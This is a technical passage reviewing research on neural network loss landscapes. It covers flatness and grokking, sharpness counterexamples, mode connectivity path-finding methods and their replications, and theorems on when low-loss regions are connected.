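In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly but keeps doing badly on held-out data, often for many thousands of steps, until its held-out accuracy suddenly climbs. The standard example is modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by, say, 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. It trains on some of the possible pairs and is tested on the rest. Grokking is useful here because memorising and generalising happen at different times, so researchers can see what else changes when generalisation begins.

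Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a small transformer on tasks of this kind and tracked relative flatness, a measure that is lower for flatter solutions. It stayed high while the network memorised the training data, then fell sharply around the time the network began to generalise.

To test for causation, Han and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded sharpness. A residual network on CIFAR-10 reached about 60% validation accuracy with this term throughout training, against about 78% without it. A vision transformer on 100 classes of ImageNet reached about 38% with the term and 43% without it. When they removed the term partway through training, accuracy recovered, and on CIFAR-10 the relative flatness value fell from about 2,210 to 1.9. They concluded that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation.

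This is probably the best causal evidence for flatness, but it does not show that flatness is necessary for generalisation. A network that scores 60% on CIFAR-10 while training pushes it towards sharpness still generalises a good deal, since guessing gives 10%. The added term also conflicts with the ordinary loss, because cross-entropy rewards confident predictions and the term has an effect only when predictions are uncertain. It may therefore harm accuracy by interfering with learning. The recovery may be partly due to the standard regularisation that Han and colleagues applied after removing the term. They also note that encouraging flatter solutions does not improve generalisation much.

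Another problem is that Han and colleagues, to save computation, used the upper bound on last-layer relative flatness that Opazo criticised, which can grow without any change in the network's predictions. In each of 45 tests, Opazo compared two copies of a network that gave identical predictions, one with its weights shifted to make the bound 100 times larger. After one training step with the sharpness term, the two copies gave different predictions in every test. Ordinary networks have much smaller shifts (in five CIFAR-10 networks, the bound started only 10% to 12% above the lowest value it could take without changing the predictions), so this flaw probably doesn't account for the whole effect.

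Opazo also repeated the long CIFAR-10 runs. The term reduced accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy recovered after the term was removed. But the runs did not consistently show the grokking pattern of memorising first and generalising later. Three of the five memorised the training data without a large enough gap in test accuracy, and the other two showed the gap but had not memorised the data. The experiments did not settle whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

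Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tried the opposite intervention and used SAM to push networks towards flatness. One- and two-layer transformers learned addition modulo 97 or 113 from 30% of the pairs, with SAM, weight decay, both or neither. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone grokked. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% did. The averages for one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 show how far flatness and generalisation came apart:

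| Training | Runs that grokked | Held-out accuracy | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Relative flatness bound (lower is flatter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | 26% | 0.0017 | 27 |
| SAM alone, radius 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 34% | 0.00001 | 0.06 |
| Weight decay alone | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.16 | 15 |
| SAM, radius 1, and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.73 | 741 |

The flattest networks had memorised and the sharpest had generalised, so pushing a network towards flatness is not enough to make it grok. The result is also evidence that flatness isn't necessary for grokking, at least by these measures, because no cut-off would put the generalising networks on the flat side and the memorising ones on the sharp side. However, none of the three measures in Harwani removes the effect of the size of the class scores, so the networks' confidence still complicates the comparison.

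SAM sped up grokking when weight decay was present. In the one-layer example, the average time to grok fell from 11,169 passes through the training data to 2,798, a fourfold gain. Because SAM computes two gradients per step, the saving in computation is closer to twofold. Harwani attributes the gain to flatter solutions, but measurements at the end of training only partly support this. In the one-layer networks, 17 of the 18 combinations of task and SAM radius ended up sharper, measured by average eigenvalue, than weight decay alone. In the two-layer networks, weight decay alone gave by far the sharpest solutions. These measurements don't show whether SAM kept the networks flatter before they grokked.

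### Equal sharpness, different generalisation

The claim that sharpness is sufficient to explain generalisation fares worst. The small-batch and large-batch networks with similar eigenvalues already count against it, and Harwani gives an exact counterexample. The input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. Two ReLU networks with one hidden layer both fit n training examples perfectly:

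- **The memorising network** has one hidden neuron per training example, which is active only for that exact input. It outputs zero for every input outside the training set.
- **The generalising network** has four hidden neurons, one for each combination of signs of the first two inputs. It is correct for every possible input.

In both networks, exactly one neuron is active for each training example. Its output is r, a scale shared by the two networks, and its output weight is 1/r or −1/r. For the squared-error loss used here, the trace of the Hessian at a perfect fit is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. The output weight contributes r², the d input weights together contribute d/r², and the offset contributes 1/r². The trace is therefore r² + (d + 1)/r² for both networks.

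With d = 10, r = 1 and 100 training examples, the memorising and generalising networks both have a trace of 12. The memorising network is right on 100 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and the generalising one is right on all of them. The squared length of the weight vector is 9,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the generalising one, so weight decay favours the generalising network.

In this example, the network that memorised is at least eight times flatter than the one that generalises, as measured by the largest eigenvalue, so using this measure to predict generalisation gives the wrong answer. The memorising network's curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions, each with an eigenvalue of 0.12. In the generalising network, many examples share a neuron and curve the loss in the same direction, so the largest eigenvalue is at least 1.

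Raw curvature fails on this counterexample, but relative flatness, the quantity that Han and colleagues defend, does not. It multiplies the squared norm of the output weights by the trace of their part of the Hessian, which gives 100 for the memorising network and 4 for the generalising one. Relative flatness succeeds here only because it includes the weight norm.

The same construction suggests why SAM might speed up grokking without causing it. In an approximation that Harwani uses, the stability limit of 2/η applies to the largest eigenvalue λ under gradient descent, but to λ(1 + γλ) under SAM, where γ grows with the SAM radius. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the highest stable λ falls from 20 to 10, so a memorising solution with an eigenvalue of 15 would be stable under gradient descent but not under SAM. Weight decay can bring a memorising network into the range between 10 and 20, since reducing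 r from a moderate value raises its curvature. SAM then helps the network leave the memorising solution, but which solution it reaches next depends on the weight norm.

Besides their counterexamples, Wen and colleagues describe settings in which flat solutions provably generalise for two-layer ReLU networks. Whether flatness is enough depends on the data and the architecture. Even a valid guarantee can be weak. The bounds in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* indicate that, for such networks, the benefit of flatness shrinks quickly as the input dimension grows.

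The right definition of sharpness can also depend on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a simple model whose prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs, with each coefficient the product of two trainable weights. With suitable scaling, its average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and its worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest absolute value. A solution with coefficients (3, 0, 0) is therefore flatter than one with (2, 2, 2) by the average-case measure (3 against 6) but sharper by the worst-case measure (3 against 2). The average-case measure predicts generalisation better when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure does when all of them matter about equally. When Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such models on data in which few inputs mattered, even the average-case measure had a rank correlation with test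 loss of only about 0.8.

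## Are separately trained networks joined by paths of low loss?

Sharpness describes the loss around one solution, but not how solutions from separate training runs are connected. In 2018, two groups independently found curved paths between such solutions along which the loss hardly rises, which suggests that the solutions lie in the same low-loss region. Many researchers had pictured them as the bottoms of separate valleys, because the loss along the straight line between two solutions usually climbs about as high as that of an untrained network.

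### Training a curve

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, joined pairs of networks that had the same architecture and training settings but different random starting weights. They fixed the two solutions, w₁ and w₂, and trained a third weight setting, θ, that pulls the path away from the straight line. In one version the path is a polygonal chain, two straight segments that meet at θ. In the other it is a quadratic Bézier curve, a smooth arc given for t between 0 and 1 by

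φ(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂

Training θ takes little more than ordinary training does:

1. Place θ halfway between the two solutions.
2. Draw a random t between 0 and 1 and compute the weights φ(t).
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of data at φ(t), multiply it by 2t(1 − t), which is the share of θ in those weights, and move θ a short way against the result.
4. Repeat until the average loss along the curve stops falling.

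The table gives results for five pairs of image classifiers. The loss is cross-entropy on the training set plus a small penalty on the weights. The "ends" columns show the worse of the two solutions, and the other columns show the worst point on the path.

| Network and dataset | Training loss: ends | Straight line | Bézier curve | Test error: ends | Straight line | Bézier curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
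| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.20 | 0.038 | 4.6% | 67% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 4.94 | 0.14 | 29.9% | 99% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.10 | 24.4% | 99% | 26.1% |

The loss at the middle of the straight line is roughly that of a network that gives every class the same probability, which is about 2.3 on ten classes and 4.6 on 100. The curves were only 1.5 times as long as the lines for VGG-16 and 2.1 times as long for ResNet-158.

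Constant accuracy along a path would be much weaker evidence of a connection than constant loss. Garipov and colleagues point out that ReLU networks without batch normalisation are always joined by a trivial path, which shrinks one network's weights to zero and then grows the other's from zero. Shrinking all the weights together, with a matching adjustment to the biases, makes the class scores smaller but keeps their order. Every network on the path except the one with all weights at zero therefore classifies as well as the trained network it came from, but the loss rises to 2.3 on ten classes. Since two such networks are always connected if the threshold for low loss is 2.3, the question is only interesting for thresholds near the loss of the trained networks.

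The trained curves pass through networks that compute different functions. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, averaging the predictions of the two end networks gave a test error of 22.0%. Averaging 50 networks spaced along a polygonal chain between them gave 21.0%, as good as averaging three independently trained networks. More than one path can join the same two networks. Two chains trained between the same pair of VGG-16 networks had bends 29.6 apart in weight space, while the networks were 50 apart.

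### Stretching an elastic band

*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) uses a method from chemistry for finding the easiest route from one arrangement of atoms to another. The method represents the path as a chain of weight settings, called pivots, with the two trained networks at its ends and imaginary springs between neighbours. Each pivot moves downhill on the loss while the springs hold the chain together.

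If the full forces from the loss and the springs act on each pivot, weak springs let the pivots slide down off the high part of the path, which the method is supposed to measure, while stiff springs pull the chain straight so that it cuts across corners of the landscape. The "nudged elastic band" avoids both problems because the loss pushes each pivot only at right angles to the path and the springs move it only along the path. Draxler and colleagues could not find one spring stiffness that worked for every network, so they dropped the springs and spaced the pivots out again at every step.

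Their version, AutoNEB, starts with a few pivots on the straight line and runs in 14 rounds. After each round it measures the loss at nine places between each pair of neighbouring pivots. It adds a pivot where the loss exceeds the value expected from the two neighbours by at least 20% of the range of losses on the path. One run takes about as much compute as training the network once.

Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks for each of several architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Among the deeper architectures, no two networks shared more than 70% of their mistakes on the test images, so these were different solutions. For a 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.0008 at the solutions and 0.0046 at the highest points of the paths between them, and test error rose from 5.6% to 6.0%. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, training loss rose from 0.043 to 0.298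 and test error from 30.3% to 32.4%. This was a sevenfold rise in loss, but in ordinary training the same network needed 71 of its 136 passes through the data to bring its loss down to 0.298. Simple convolutional networks had proportionally smaller rises, of 10% to 40%, but from much higher starting losses. The absolute rise in loss shrank as networks became wider and deeper.

### What a found path proves

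Every path between two solutions must climb to at least a certain loss. Nobody can compute this minimum in a space of a million dimensions, but the highest loss on any known path is an upper bound on it. The bound can be very loose. In the two-weight network, the hyperbola joins (4, ¼) to (¼, 4) at zero loss, but the straight line between them gives a bound of 12.4, and a path of two straight segments meeting at (1, 1) gives 0.32.

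A failed search, however, doesn't prove that no low-loss path exists, because the search may have missed it. Proving that a barrier is real requires showing that every path crosses it, which no search can do but the sign argument did for (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

Paths can also be joined, so if the loss never exceeds 0.02 on a path from A to B and 0.03 on a path from B to C, then it never exceeds 0.03 on the combined path from A to C. Nine paths that connect ten solutions are therefore enough to bound the loss for all 45 pairs. When AutoNEB returned a high-loss path, Draxler and colleagues looked for a lower detour through other solutions. Their reported figures are averages over the nine paths that remained. These averages slightly understate the bound for a typical pair, because the bound for two solutions several steps apart is the highest loss on any path along the route.

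Even when the algorithms find a path of low loss, they measure the loss at only finitely many points along it, so they would miss a narrow spike between two of those points. Close sampling makes such a miss unlikely but does not rule it out.

### Do the 2018 results hold up?

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, reran both methods and could not get either to work reliably. AutoNEB, with its original code and settings, found paths between four pairs of 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, with peak training losses between 0.52 and 1.65. Draxler and colleagues had reported an average of 0.032 for the same architecture. They warned that single runs can fail, and their detours would remove some bad paths, but four poor results out of four are hard to reconcile with that average.

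The complaint about Garipov and colleagues is that their released training script uses the same random seed unless the user changes it, so running it twice gives two networks with the same starting weights. Tian and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks this way and compared their weights layer by layer. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.45 to 0.98. With different seeds it was close to zero. When Tian and colleagues applied the curve method to two networks with different seeds, the training loss on the path exceeded 1.15.

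This casts more doubt on the released code than on the original finding. Garipov and colleagues state that their networks had different random initialisations, and they ran their curve experiments in TensorFlow, whereas the faulty script is in PyTorch. Still, a failed replication on the architecture in their table is a reason not to rely on the 2018 numbers alone.

Tian and colleagues' own method, Low-Loss Path Finding, walks from one solution to the other in small steps and repairs the network after each one:

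1. Move some of the layers a small part of the way towards the destination, typically 0.1% of the remaining distance.
2. Rescale each of those layers so that its weights have the same variance as at the start.
3. Train the network briefly with a small learning rate until its loss is below a threshold, such as 0.04.
4. Rescale again, and take the result as the next point on the path.

The rescaling matters because two unrelated weight vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so their average is only about 71% as long as either. Without rescaling, the layers' weights shrink along the path between the networks, and networks with shrunken weights are hard to train. The peak loss for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.04 to around 0.2 when the weights were not rescaled.

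The choice of layers matters even more. Moving every layer at once worked for a small network on handwritten digits, but with ResNet-18 the walk stopped at the barrier. Tian and colleagues therefore start with the layers nearest the input and add later ones in stages. If the two networks have weights of different sizes, for example because they trained with different weight decay, a second procedure first shrinks the larger weights while keeping that network's loss low.

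On CIFAR-10, they joined at least ten pairs of networks for each of ResNet-18 and two newer designs, one of them a small transformer. The loss curves were nearly the same from pair to pair. Peak training loss stayed below 0.1, and extra tuning brought the peak on one ResNet-18 path below 0.006. For a pair of small transformers that AutoNEB failed to connect, their method found a path with a peak just under 0.3. That peak is not very low, but it illustrates why AutoNEB's failure was not evidence of a barrier.

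Finding a path between two ResNet-18 networks took the equivalent of at least 3,584 passes through the training data, compared with 30 to train each network. Even with this much training, the method finds a path rather than creating one, because every point on the path is a weight setting whose loss was already low before the search began.

Tian and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks at a constant high learning rate with no weight decay, which made them sharper by two measures, one of them relative flatness. Their method found low-loss paths joining these networks too. Sharp solutions are therefore not isolated, at least for this network, and whether two solutions are connected seems to be a separate question from how sharp they are.

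### Low on the training set, or on the test set?

All of these methods search for low training loss. The results are more mixed on whether the networks on the path also do well on new data.

In the 2018 results, test error along the paths mostly stayed close to its value at the ends. The polygonal chain between two Wide ResNets was an exception. Test error on it reached 10.4%, compared with 4.6% at the ends, although every network measured on the chain classified all the training images correctly. Garipov and colleagues also joined two recurrent networks trained to predict the next word in a text. Test perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, rose from 79 to 84 along the Bézier curve and to 616 along the straight line.

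Along the paths Tian and colleagues found for ResNet-18, training loss stayed low but test loss rose. They attribute the rise to the search, which does not use the test set.

The claim that there is no barrier mainly concerns training loss. Networks in one connected region can fit the training data equally well but generalise differently, so connectivity alone cannot distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

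### From paths to volumes

If paths are not unique, the region around them may be wide in many directions. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* using simplexes, which generalize line segments, triangles and tetrahedra to higher dimensions. A simplex is convenient because its corners determine it completely and it is easy to draw random points from it.

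Their method extends the trained bend. It starts with finished networks as the fixed corners of a shape and adds new corners one at a time. Each new corner is trained to minimize the average loss of five networks drawn at random from the shape, minus a small multiple of the logarithm of the shape's volume. Without the volume term, the new corner could settle on top of an old one, leaving the shape with no volume.

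Benton and colleagues joined four VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-100 using three shared corners, and seven trained on CIFAR-10 using nine. They then measured how many dimensions the region between two CIFAR-10 networks has by adding corners until its volume collapsed. At the eleventh corner, the volume fell from a maximum of about 10⁵ to about 10⁻⁴. All 25 networks they sampled from each shape had a training accuracy above 98%.

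The region therefore has at least ten dimensions. The true number could be higher, because the collapse at the eleventh corner is only a failed search, just as the true barrier between two networks could be lower than the one along a found path. Ten is also very few compared with the millions of weights in VGG-16, and 98% training accuracy is a looser standard than the near-zero loss of the best paths. But the result counts against the picture of thin tunnels between isolated valleys, since every point in the shared part of the shape is the bend of a different low-loss path.

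### Solutions from different optimisers

Most of these studies join networks trained with the same kind of optimiser. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared SGD, using batches of 64 images, with L-BFGS, using the whole training set at every step. L-BFGS is a quasi-Newton method, meaning it estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and uses the estimate to choose its direction.

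Their path-finding algorithm, FourierPathFinder, writes the path as the straight line plus ten sine waves, each multiplied by a trainable vector of weights:

ω(t) = t ωᵢ + (1 − t) ωⱼ + Σ bₙ sin(nπt)

The waves vanish at t = 0 and t = 1, so the ends of the path stay fixed. The algorithm places 50 points along the path and adjusts the vectors bₙ to minimise the sum of the points' losses plus a penalty on the squared distances between neighbouring points. The penalty keeps the path short and the points evenly spaced. If it is too weak, the points cluster in the low areas near the two solutions and cross the barrier in a few long steps, so they understate the loss along the path. In a two-dimensional test landscape, the highest point was about 1.10 on the straight line and about 0.65 on the trained paths, where it hardly depended on the strength of the penalty.

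Yu and Morozov trained four small networks on images of handwritten digits: a fully connected network, a convolutional one, a recurrent one, and an autoencoder, which learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. They trained each network 75 times with each optimiser and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. They then searched for paths between 300 random pairs. In every network except the autoencoder, the paths between SGD solutions had lower peaks than those between L-BFGS solutions, on both training and test loss, even though the L-BFGS solutions had lower training loss. The peaks differed in the same way for versions saved earlier in training, when test loss was at its lowest.

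Yu and Morozov interpret this as support for the view that SGD finds flatter, better connected regions. Their data fit the claim about connectivity, but the claim about flatness does not follow because they did not measure sharpness.

The L-BFGS solutions were further apart in weight space, and the same ten sine waves may work less well over a longer distance, so part of the difference in barriers could come from the path search. The two optimisers also differ in both batch noise and their use of curvature, so the experiment can't attribute the difference to either one. Overfitting is not a clear explanation, since training L-BFGS for longer raised the barriers in only two of the four networks.

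### Beyond image classifiers

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) applies a version of the Low-Loss Path Finding method to two other kinds of model. One is a diffusion model, which learns to generate pictures, here of flowers, by removing noise from images. The other is NanoCLIP, a small contrastive model that learns to match photographs with their captions. Tian is also the first author of the paper that introduced the original method, so this is not an independent check.

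Both models needed a new order for moving the layers. The diffusion model compresses an image and then expands it, with direct links between matching stages, so the algorithm works from the outermost stages inwards and keeps matching stages close together in the order. For NanoCLIP, it alternates between the image half and the text half. In the repair step, Yao and colleagues also had to replace SGD with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight.

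For NanoCLIP, training loss on the path peaked at 0.09 and training accuracy never fell below 95%, while AutoNEB's path reached a loss of 6.69 and an accuracy of 5%. For the diffusion model, training loss peaked at 0.03 on the path and 0.17 on AutoNEB's, but the peaks in test loss were much closer, at 0.15 and 0.18. Yao and colleagues also generated 1,000 images from each of 41 networks along the diffusion path. Training loss was about the same throughout, but the images from the middle were generally worse than those from the ends, by a standard score that compares them with real pictures. Each result comes from one pair of networks.

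The method has also worked on the modular addition task from the grokking experiments. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) describes paths between separately trained networks along which the loss on the complete set of sums stays near 0.001.

The direct evidence covers various convolutional networks, small transformers, small recurrent networks, an autoencoder, one diffusion model and one contrastive model. Most of the image classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the largest have tens of millions of weights. Tian and colleagues used only a ten-class subset of ImageNet and left out standard vision transformers because of the cost.

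For current language models, Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, report small barriers on straight lines between models with billions of weights, but only after changing the weights in ways that preserve each model's function. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) starts with the same kind of change in transformers trained on about 983 million tokens, and finds that adding a trainable bend to the path then removes most of the remaining barrier. A low-loss path to an altered copy of a network does not automatically give one to the original, since the copy may be far from the original in weight space.

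Tian and colleagues conjecture that all solutions SGD reaches, regardless of seed or training settings, belong to one connected low-loss region. Every path found so far is consistent with this, but finding more paths cannot prove it, and the existing theorems cover only simpler networks under strong assumptions.

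## Why would the low-loss region be connected?

The two-weight network f(x) = abx has solutions on two separate branches, with a loss barrier of height 1 between them. Adding a second hidden neuron removes this barrier. The wider network computes f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, where a₁ and a₂ are the weights into the two neurons and b₁ and b₂ are the weights out of them. On the same training example, its loss is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)².

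### A path through a spare neuron

Write the weights in the order (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂). The narrow network's solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) become (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0), with the second neuron idle. The path (cos t, cos t, sin t, sin t) joins them as t goes from 0° to 180°:

1. Between 0° and 90°, the second neuron takes over from the first. At 60° the weights are about (0.5, 0.5, 0.87, 0.87), and the neurons contribute 0.25 and 0.75.
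2. At 90° the weights are (0, 0, 1, 1). The first neuron is now idle, so its weights can change sign without affecting the output.
3. Between 90° and 180°, the first neuron takes over again, this time with negative weights.

The two contributions are cos² t and sin² t, which always add up to 1, so the loss is zero throughout.

The largest Hessian eigenvalue at a solution of the wide network is 2(a₁² + b₁² + a₂² + b₂²), which equals 4 everywhere on this path. It is also 4 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the narrow network, where no low-loss path exists. If the narrow network gets two extra weights that don't affect its output, its full 4-by-4 Hessian equals the wide network's at both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0), but its solutions still form two separate pieces. The curvature at the solutions is therefore not enough to determine whether a low-loss path joins them. Neither is adaptive sharpness,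 at least for small perturbations, because it depends only on the Hessian and the weights.

Many proofs that low-loss regions are connected use this move, and they differ mainly in where they find the idle neuron.

### Early theorems

Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, proved that for networks without nonlinear functions, like the one above, the low-loss region is connected at every threshold if each hidden layer is wider than the smaller of the input and output sizes. The result assumes squared-error loss and no penalty on the weights. In the example both sizes are 1, so two neurons are enough and one is not.

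If the low-loss region is connected at every threshold, there are also no bad local minima, meaning points with lower loss than everything around them but higher loss than the global minimum. If such a point existed, we could set the threshold to its loss, and some path would lead from it to the global minimum without ever exceeding that loss. This is impossible because the loss rises as soon as a path leaves the point.

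The low-loss region of a ReLU network can be disconnected. In one of Freeman and Bruna's counterexamples, the data come in two clusters and the network has two hidden neurons. Swapping the neurons in one solution gives another. Every path between the two solutions passes through a point where the neurons' incoming weight vectors lie along the same line, and the loss there is at least ½.

Their main theorem covers one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, with a penalty on the weights and the loss averaged over the whole data distribution. A path joins any two solutions whose loss is at most λ, and the loss along it never exceeds the larger of λ and a number ε. As m grows, ε shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/n), where n is the number of inputs. This is because some neurons in a very wide layer have nearly the same incoming weights, so one can replace another with little change in the loss. The guaranteed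 rate is very slow. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels, halving m^(−1/n) takes 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) times as many neurons.

### One extra neuron joins the reordered copies

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A solution with r different neurons in one hidden layer therefore has r! copies. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, studied networks just wide enough to reach zero loss. They assumed that the solution is unique apart from reordering, so its copies are isolated points, and proved that adding one neuron to each hidden layer connects them all.

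The path swaps a working neuron with the idle one in three straight segments. First, the idle neuron's incoming weights move until they match the working neuron's. Then the working neuron's outgoing weights are transferred to the idle neuron. The neuron that was working is now idle, so its incoming weights can change freely. With a minimal width of three, adding a fourth neuron turns six isolated points into one connected set of 60 flat pieces. In 24 of them, one neuron has zero outgoing weights, and in the other 36, two neurons share the same incoming weights. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. It also applies only to copies of one solution, and separately trained networks need not be copies of each other.

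Sign flips also produce copies of a solution. According to *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026), Sussmann showed in 1992 that the function of a minimal-width network determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips. The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) differ by such a flip.

A connected set of solutions can still be hard to find. Şimşek and colleagues trained networks on data generated by a four-neuron network. With five neurons, only some of 50 random starts reached zero loss, while with 45 neurons training succeeded consistently. They explain this by showing that each critical point of a narrower network, where the gradient is zero, reappears in a wider network as many flat sets of critical points. If at least 30 neurons are needed to reach zero loss and the network has 31, their formulas give about 6.6 times as many of these flat sets for each distinct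 critical point of a 29-neuron network as there are flat pieces of solutions. In much wider networks, the pieces of solutions outnumber these flat sets.

### More neurons than training examples

In *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, Nguyen (2021) proved that the low-loss region is connected at every loss threshold if the first hidden layer has N + 1 neurons, where N is the number of training examples. The network can have any depth, but each later layer must be narrower than the one before it. The activation function must be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, and its outputs must cover all real numbers. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive constant, meets these conditions, but plain ReLU does not.

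The proof finds its idle neuron by counting. To move one network's first layer to another's:

1. Write each neuron's outputs on the training examples as a list of N numbers. Among N + 1 such lists, at least one is a weighted sum of the others.
2. Transfer that neuron's outgoing weights to the others in the same proportions. The network's outputs on the training set do not change, and the neuron is now idle.
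3. Choose a neuron k whose incoming weights still differ from the target. Copy them to the idle neuron and move k's outgoing weights across, which makes k idle.
4. Move k's incoming weights to their target values, and repeat until the first layers match.

An earlier theorem then gives a path for the remaining layers. The result in Nguyen's previous paper, *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019), required 2N neurons.

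With N examples, N neurons are not always enough to make the low-loss region connected. With N neurons, the lists form a square table, and for suitable data a perfect fit requires this table to have a non-zero determinant. Swapping two neurons gives another solution but reverses the determinant's sign, so any path between the two solutions must cross a point where the determinant is zero and the fit fails. In the two-weight network, the table is the single number a, which cannot go from 1 to −1 without passing through 0. This argument works only when the network has at least as many outputs as hidden neurons, so for a ten-class classifier it proves disconnection only up to ten neurons.

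### Solutions with neurons to spare

Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, looked for the idle neurons in the trained solutions themselves. They call a solution ε-dropout stable if at least half the neurons in each hidden layer can be switched off, and the remaining ones rescaled, with a rise in loss of at most ε. (The condition must also hold when only the later layers lose neurons.) They proved that a path joins any two such solutions of a ReLU network, A and B, on which the loss exceeds the worse of the two by at most ε:

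1. Switch off half of A's neurons, one layer at a time.
2. Build a halved copy of B in the idle neurons. It has no effect yet, because its weights into the output layer are zero.
3. Gradually move the output layer's weights from A's half to B's half.
4. Clear A's half, reorder the neurons and restore the rest of B.

In step 3, the network's output is a weighted average of the outputs of the two halved networks. The usual losses are convex, so the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. The loss during this step therefore never rises above that of the worse halved network.

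The widened example satisfies the condition with ε = 0, since removing the idle neuron from (1, 1, 0, 0) doesn't change the loss. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks with three layers of 32 filters, trained on handwritten digits without dropout. For each network, they sampled 20 random sets of filters to keep and used the best one. The networks were fairly dropout stable by this test, but dropout stability requires only that one good subset exists, which is a weaker condition than surviving the removal of filters at random.

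They also considered a stronger condition, that noise added in one layer hardly changes the later layers. Under this condition, a path of ten straight segments is enough at any depth. For two VGG-11 networks that satisfied it, training loss stayed fairly low along a constructed path but peaked at 2.34 on the straight line between them. Those networks were trained with dropout, and without it the first few layers met the condition less well.

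*Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Shevchenko and Mondelli, 2019) derives dropout stability from training instead of assuming it. The paper studies networks whose output is an average over their neurons, trained by SGD with small steps, using each example once. In a wide layer, the trained neurons behave almost like independent draws from one distribution, so a subset gives nearly the same average as the whole layer.

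For one hidden layer of m neurons, the bound on the barrier shrinks like √(log m / m), so going from 100 neurons to 10,000 cuts it about sevenfold. The bound applies to the expected loss on new data along a path of seven straight segments. For deeper networks, the bound scales as √((d + log m) / m), where d is the number of inputs, and the proof keeps the first and last layers fixed during training. Both results agree with the finding of Draxler and colleagues that barriers shrink as networks get wider. However, the constants in the one-layer bound grow exponentially with training time, which makes it less useful.

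*When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* (2021) relaxes the condition further. Its bound allows the smaller sub-networks to be retrained, and the layers can have far fewer neurons than there are training examples.

### Star-shaped regions

The paths in these proofs have many segments, but the ones that Garipov and colleagues found had only two. A region is star-shaped if it contains a central point from which the straight line to every other point in the region stays inside it. A two-segment path through the centre then connects any two points without leaving the region.

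Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A "student" network with m neurons learns to match the outputs of a "teacher" network whose M neurons point in perpendicular directions. In every perfect solution, each student neuron is either zero or points in one teacher direction, and the lengths of the student neurons pointing in each teacher direction add up to 1. The straight line between two solutions has zero loss exactly when no student neuron points in one teacher direction in the first solution and a different one in the second.

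A centre for two solutions therefore needs, for each teacher direction, a neuron that neither solution uses for another direction. Such neurons almost always exist in a wide network. With four teacher neurons and 100 student neurons, their formula gives at least a 98.9% chance that two randomly drawn solutions share a centre. Guaranteeing the same chance for five solutions takes about 6,100 student neurons, because the required width grows exponentially with the number of solutions.

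Some pairs of solutions, such as (1, 1, 0, 0, …) and (−1, −1, 0, 0, …) in the product network, share no centre, however many spare neurons there are. A straight line from the first to a centre stays at zero loss only if the centre's a₁ and b₁ add up to 2, and a line from the second does so only if they add up to −2. The two solutions are still connected by other paths. Lin and colleagues proved that such pairs are exceptions, and that with at least four hidden neurons, three segments join any two solutions.

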